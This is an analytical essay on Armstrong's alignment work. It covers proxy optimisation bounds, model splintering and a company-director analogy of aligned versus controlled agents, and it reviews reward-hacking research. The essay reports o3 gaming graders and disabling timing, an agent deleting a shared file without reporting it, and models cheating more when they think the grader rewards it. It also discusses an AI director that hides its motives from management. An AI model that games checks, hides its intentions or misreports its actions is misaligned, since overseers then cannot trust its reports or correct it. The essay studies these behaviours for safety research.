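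In Yudkowsky's example, even one and a half would be enough. The highest estimate for a losing action would typically fall from about $96 to -$54, while the highest for a good action would fall only from about $12 to $9. But this works only if the AI knows which estimates are unreliable. If it thinks all ten are equally reliable, it subtracts the same amount from each and still picks a losing action, which is Yudkowsky's point. Rohin Shah liked the argument about unfamiliar states but pointed to a further gap: a correct account of good reasoning doesn't tell anyone how to train a neural network to follow it.

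### What staying close can guarantee

Researchers have since studied mathematically when it is safe to optimise a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) found that optimising a proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments in small simulated worlds. It also proves that stopping early enough avoids the drop, provided the designers know a limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a general-purpose AI will become harmful, so its developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

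The closest result to Armstrong's idea comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a *base policy*, some known way of behaving such as ordinary surgery, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. They then prove a limit on how badly a new policy can do:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. D, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, measures departure from the base policy and grows quickly if the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. If r is 0.8, the weight on departure is 0.6. A policy that gains 1 on the proxy with a departure of 1.2 must gain at least 0.35 on the true reward. With a departure of 2, the minimum falls to -0.25, so the policy might lower the true reward.

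The correlation therefore sets the weight that had to be guessed in the surgery example. Designers still have to estimate the correlation with a reward they can't write down. The theorem also covers only policies that take actions the base policy sometimes takes. If surgeons never use lasers, using the laser and using the acid are both infinite departures from the base policy. Armstrong's AI can avoid this problem by measuring departure in features that appear in the records, such as survival, but then it must assume that people care only about those features.

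Laidlaw and colleagues also found that it matters whether the AI stays close in its actions or in the situations it reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses each looked normal but together led to dangerous glucose levels. These are the true rewards in three of their simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
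|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | -2.28 | -12.26 | -72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | -57.38 | -29.57 | -599.0 |
| Penalty on unusual actions | -1.29 | -12.29 | -74.8 |
| Penalty on unusual situations and actions | -1.15 | -11.17 | -47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | -0.93 | -2.65 | -43.4 |

This supports Armstrong's decision to look at what happens to patients rather than at the surgeon's movements. The results make the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers report the weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer couldn't see. In the pandemic simulation, staying close also gave up most of the possible improvement.

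Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, the *KL divergence*. It measures how much likelier the new policy's choices are under that policy than under the base policy, averaged on a logarithmic scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose that a base model gives a useless answer once in 10 quadrillion tries, and that a flaw in the proxy gives this answer 100 million points. A new model that gives the answer once in a million tries gains 100 points on average without being any more useful, and its KL divergence is only about 0.00002. Laidlaw's measure would put the departure at about 100, so the trick would incur a substantial penalty.

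Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can make the true result as good as you like. They tested reward models whose errors looked light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent.

Even a penalty that succeeds in keeping a surgical AI close to how surgeons operate may not help, because the AI will keep their bad habits too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a model trained on problems where an automatic checker accepts some cheating answers as well as honest ones. Under a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model, the best policy makes every accepted answer to a problem more likely by the same factor. If one in five accepted answers was a cheat before training, one in five still is afterwards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise finds that closeness to the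 base model limits how much the rate of cheating can change but guarantees neither less cheating nor more correct answers.

The base policy is often itself a learned imitation of people, which adds another source of error. If the imitator assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to using acid, a strong optimiser can exploit that. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure, on the principle "Don't do anything I might never do".

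Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train policies to do well under the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. That reward can be arbitrarily bad where the base policy never went. In a second version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This improved the policies further and showed which features they were vulnerable on, but it still depends on the AI having the right features.

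### When features come apart

Later in 2020, Armstrong made this the centre of his work under the name *model splintering*. A concept usually stands for several features that go together. It splinters when the AI moves to a new situation, or to a better model of the world, where those features no longer go together. In one example, an AI gets a reward when people click a button to say they are happy with a conversation. It notices that these people also smile. Then some smiling people leave without clicking, and some bored people click at random, so the AI has to work out whether the reward was for smiles or clicks.

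Splintering gives the AI a reason to be cautious at a particular moment, which the fixed weight in the surgery example didn't. The AI can act freely as long as every reasonable reading of its goal recommends the same action, but it should become conservative or ask when the readings disagree. The acid splinters "successful operation" at once, because it destroys the cancer but also kills the patient.

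Armstrong also tried to write the feature distribution as a formula, scoring each outcome by the logarithm of its probability in training. He thought this was almost certainly too strict. For instance, if the date is a feature, everything after training looks abnormal. Designers would have to let some features vary freely, and each one they exempt creates another opportunity for error.

A commenter warned that no measure of uncertainty will catch every bad situation before it does harm. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and only part of the process. He also acknowledges that a capable enough AI could predict people's answer to each question, and so choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. People would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, with some extra caution.

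By the time of his 2022 interview with AXRP, he was calling the task *concept extrapolation*: extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as physicists did with mass after special relativity. In August 2026 he set out a programme to build this ability, now called *value generalisation*, in three stages:

1. The AI recognises when a situation has gone beyond what its values were trained for, in a way that matters to those values, and stops.
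2. It works out which concepts and values are relevant, so that it can ask people a useful question.
3. It extends the values correctly with less and less help.

The first stage would be useful even if the others failed, since an AI that stops before using the acid avoids the worst mistake. In the programme's last post, Armstrong argues for doing the work in a company that can keep it private, because he thinks the same ability would make AIs more capable in general. He would rather add this ability to weak systems now than to powerful ones later.

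### Do language models already generalise?

The programme assumes that language models lack what Armstrong calls *strong generalisation*, the human ability to plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He says they remix vast amounts of data and that engineers patch the gaps. As a test, he told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about someone who grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale, rather stupid individual isn't human. Claude concluded that the individual was human. It mentioned the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man, but didn't raise the possibility that the individual was a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading and says he meant it to be. Still, this was a single question, and many people would have given the same answer.

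The broader claim looks doubtful by late 2026. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. It is hard to call their solutions remixes of known answers. Armstrong also told a commenter that fully autonomous cars didn't exist because their AI couldn't cope with novelty. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. His point still has some force, because the cars stay within areas Waymo has mapped and can get remote guidance from people.

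Armstrong says that the programme doesn't depend on this claim and would become more urgent if models began to generalise well. His better argument is that values differ from facts in how errors are found. A proof checker can reject a bad proof and a crash can expose a bad driving rule, but no experiment shows an AI that it has wrongly extended the concept of "suffering" to new cases. An AI may also know what people would want and still not pursue it.

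One commenter replied that language models absorb human values by learning from human writing, and so generalise about as widely as people do unless later training undermines this. Another thought it already had, and pointed out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had been unable to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated so much. That would show a model pursuing the wrong goal, which it could do even if it understood human values well.

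## A company division: serving the goal or obeying management

In the fourth post, Armstrong adds managers, who have to decide whether to trust the AI. He builds the case on the idea of a *mesa-optimiser*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on a goal it represents internally. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that perform well. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser, and its goal may differ from the one its designers trained it for. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who can plan, some of whom plan to have no children.

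"Risks from Learned Optimization" includes a maze example much like the one in Armstrong's second post. It also warns that a mesa-optimiser isn't a smaller agent inside a larger one. Armstrong acknowledges this but imagines one as a subordinate anyway, because that lets him compare it to a human, the director of a company division. But managers tell a director what the job is, whereas nobody writes a mesa-optimiser's goal, which is whatever training happened to produce. A director can therefore tell the job apart from what the company wants, while a trained network may not be able to make a similar distinction.

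### Widgets and budgets

The director makes widgets, which the company uses for some larger purpose. Armstrong distinguishes three goals:

- The company's goal is what management ultimately wants.
- The assigned task is to make as many widgets as possible within the budget.
- The control goal is to keep management well informed and able to change the director's orders.

An *aligned agent* wants to achieve the company's goal and treats its assigned task as information about how to do that. A *controlled agent* wants to do its assigned task and meet the control goal, and would give up the company's goal completely to do so. A third kind of agent wants to achieve both the company's goal and the control goal.

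Management doesn't fully understand what the director wants, so it uses a crude safeguard. If the division underspends, management cuts its budget the next year. If it overspends, management reprimands the director, and fires one who does it too often, but doesn't cut the budget. Armstrong considers what a capable director of each kind would do in three situations:

| Situation | Aligned | Controlled | Both |
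|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the budget is left, and next year the division will need only 90% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10% of the budget is left, but next year the division will need all of it | Waste the rest | Uncertain | Probably waste the rest |
| The budget is spent, and widgets are unusually valuable this year | Overspend | Nothing | Overspend |

In the first situation, the division doesn't need the money, so all three directors leave it unspent and accept the cut.

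In the second case, the aligned director wastes the remaining money to prevent a cut that would hurt the company. The controlled director has a conflict, because its task requires a full budget next year but wasting the money would mislead management. If it can report what it is doing, it will probably spend the money and say so. Otherwise, it may leave the money unspent to keep the accounts accurate. The director that is both aligned and controlled has the same conflict but cares more about the result for the company, so it is more likely to waste the money.

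In the third case, the aligned director goes over budget because the extra widgets are worth it. The controlled director stays within budget because pursuing the company's goal isn't its job, though it may tell management about the opportunity. The director that is both aligned and controlled also goes over budget.

Some invented figures show why Armstrong is less sure about "both" in the second situation. Suppose that wasting $100,000 now prevents a loss of $150,000 next year. The aligned director wastes it, for a net gain of $50,000. The director that is both also counts the harm of accounts that wrongly suggest the division needed its whole budget. If it judges that harm to be greater than $50,000, it doesn't spend the money. Overspending is less misleading because it appears in the accounts and management can respond.

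Armstrong thinks a director that is both aligned and controlled is generally the best design when management is unsure of the director. Keeping management in control means this director serves the company a little less well than a perfectly aligned one would. But it is less likely to fail badly, because management has a better chance of noticing and correcting a director who has misunderstood the company's goal. A purely controlled director doesn't protect the company from management's mistakes, because it has no reason of its own to care whether its orders are wrong.

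Control can also suffer from Goodhart's law. A director who sends management a thousand pages a day has technically informed it, but nobody will understand what the division is doing. Armstrong says that kind of understanding isn't easy to define. He says a well-intentioned controlled agent would have to work out what management meant by control, much as the classifier had to work out what people meant by "dumbbell".

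### What management can see

The aligned director departs from its orders only when it believes it knows better than management. To management, its waste and overspending look like the conduct of a dangerous director with its own goals. The aligned director would explain why its actions were good for the company, but a dangerous one would offer the same explanation. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who can't fully observe its motives or knowledge.

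Suppose management thinks a director is 90 percent likely to be aligned and 10 percent likely to be dangerous. If both kinds would overspend and give the same reasons, overspending doesn't change those odds. If the company employed only controlled directors, who never overspend, an unauthorised purchase would be a clear warning. Armstrong concludes that dangerous agents are harder to catch when aligned but uncontrolled agents could also exist. His preferred design partly shares this problem, because it also overspends.

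He then considers what happens if management mistakes one kind of director for another. If it thinks a controlled director is aligned, it may approve strange decisions because it assumes the director knows something it doesn't. The director could then sacrifice the company's goal to widget production without anyone objecting.

Armstrong thinks it "isn't much of a problem" if management believes an aligned director is controlled. A weak or ignorant director should behave as if controlled anyway. A powerful one would probably want management to keep its mistaken belief, since management might otherwise restrict the director or turn it off. This director would almost always follow orders, but would use gaps in management's understanding to push results towards what the company really wants.

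Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for a misaligned system that behaves as if it were aligned, and Armstrong's director hides its real motives in a similar way. Its motives are good, but management can't check that. A director that was slightly wrong about the company's goal would think its secrecy equally justified, and the secrecy would prevent anyone from correcting the error. Good intentions are therefore not enough to make an agent safe. It also has to accept outcomes it considers somewhat worse so that people can find out when it is wrong.

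A controlled agent need not be honest either. Armstrong's example is a company where management expects every director to inflate budget requests by 10 percent. If a director needs $1 million and asks for exactly that, management will think the division needs only about $909,000, so a director who wants to give management an accurate picture asks for $1.1 million. That makes sense if everyone knows the custom, but if the director is wrong about what management expects, the inflated figure misleads management. An outside auditor also can't easily tell a helpful exaggeration from a selfish one.

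Two AI developers have published rules for their models that resemble "both", serving the goal and obeying management. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to have good values and not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. OpenAI based the October 2026 version of its Model Spec on faithfulness to human intent. Its models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. Armstrong suggests that the company's goal might come first and control second, whereas Anthropic generally puts oversight ahead of Claude's other values for now, and wants Claude to voice disagreement openly instead of acting on it in secret. A director who followed either set of rules would probably report the valuable widgets and wait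 for permission to overspend. Both companies also value honesty in its own right, and Anthropic's standard rules out even white lies, so the inflated budget request would be hard to defend.

### Knowing and caring

Rohin Shah liked the whole sequence. When someone describes a problem in AI safety, he often asks why it doesn't affect people too and how they have dealt with it, and he thought Armstrong had mostly reasoned this way. He found it plausible that, with enough caution, many of the problems are "not that bad if the AI is well-intentioned", even when it has very little information, finds it hard to communicate with people or divides the world into the wrong concepts. His verdict seems fair for the classifier and the maze. But it depends on the AI being well-intentioned, and people had been arguing about that condition for years.

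Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought that a capable AI would more or less meet it. His *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought this was close to a contradiction, because an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would understand that people violently object to the plan. To commit to the plan anyway, the AI would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt while knowing that its concepts are vague and its reasoning can go wrong.

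Loosemore thinks the mistake comes from picturing AI as a logic engine that applies a written goal literally. He expects real AIs to be more like brains, in which huge numbers of weak constraints act together and no single goal statement can override the rest. He points out that nobody has built a general intelligence that works like a logic engine, while about seven billion people already have brains of the other kind. Designers could also add code that makes the AI consult its programmers whenever its plans seem to conflict with what they meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that it should have to ask them before doing that.

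Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Bensinger agrees that a superintelligent genie would understand a wish, perhaps better than the person who made it. But he argues that the genie would act on the wish only in the way that suited its own values, and understanding someone's values doesn't mean sharing them. He also considers telling the AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them. Someone has to write that instruction into the early, less capable AI, which will apply it as written. If the instruction is slightly wrong, the later AI will know what its makers meant but have no reason to correct it.

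Loosemore and Bensinger disagree less than they seem to. Designers have to add Loosemore's checking code on purpose, so he needs somebody to build in a concern for what the programmers meant. Bensinger doesn't deny that this is possible, only that intelligence provides it automatically. They still disagree about how hard it is to build. Loosemore's reply about the rewiring works only if the check covers everything that could influence the programmers' answer, including how the AI describes its plans.

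Language models have changed this part of the dispute. Bensinger assumed that designers would have to specify good values before the AI could understand them. Today's models learn a great deal from human writing about what people want, long before anyone gives them much power, and developers can refer to those ideas in ordinary language. Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI forecasting, argued when GPT-4 was current that models trained to follow instructions seem to act on what people intend, and that this should make people somewhat more hopeful. He conceded that what works for GPT-4 might not work for a superintelligence.

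### Models that know better

The clearest evidence for Bensinger's distinction comes from cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming and AI research tasks. When o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed, and it disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In another task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when METR said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

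Telling o3 what the designers wanted didn't reduce its cheating. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs for each prompt, that increase could easily be chance. Cheating was rare in METR's larger set of tasks, at 0.7 percent of runs, but more than 43 times as common in the smaller set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. Even so, o3 is a neural network, which makes it much closer to Loosemore's second kind of AI than to a logic engine, and that design didn't make it act on what it understood.

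Newer models respond better to such instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three different prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often thought it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Armstrong's advice about asking questions could help with the misunderstandings, but not when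 a model already knows the answer.

By December 2026, the best models cheated very little in some tests. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the 20 models, at 62.8 percent. He describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

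A difference that large suggests developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a low cheating score has two explanations, just as good conduct does in Armstrong's company. The model may care about what the user wants, or it may want a good mark and have learned that cheating lowers its mark.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these explanations. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that hadn't included safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. An honest model should behave much the same whichever documents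 it was trained on, while a reward-seeking model should do whatever it has been trained to believe the grader rewards.

Next, the researchers gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the shares of runs in which each copy broke it:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
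| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest if it believes the grader wants honesty, and is mostly dishonest otherwise. Højmark and colleagues instilled this belief through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test. They also checked the method on a model that others had trained to cheat. On a choice between two programming styles, that model's tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results show that training for capability alone can produce something like Armstrong's dangerous director, who behaves well as long as good behaviour seems advantageous. Released models may behave differently, because they do get safety training.

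Safety training might change this if it teaches more than which answers score well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model initially gave in 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

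In the most efficient training data, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice, but the AI faced no such temptations itself. Training on this data reduced the misconduct to about 1 percent, using 1/28 of the text that the larger set of temptation examples needed for the same result. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate rose to 19 percent.

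Documents about a model's intended values can also affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them identical alignment training, and found that the models could learn different values. This partly answers the maze robot's problem, because the documents help select one of the goals that fit the same examples.

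These results support Loosemore's hope that designers can get an AI to act on its understanding of people, though the designers had to train it to do so, as Bensinger would expect. The results are weaker evidence about motives. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on which character it was playing. They also measured conduct, and a model that wanted only a good grade could behave well if it guessed that someone was grading it. Running Højmark's test on the same model before and after this training could show whether the training made it care less about the grader.
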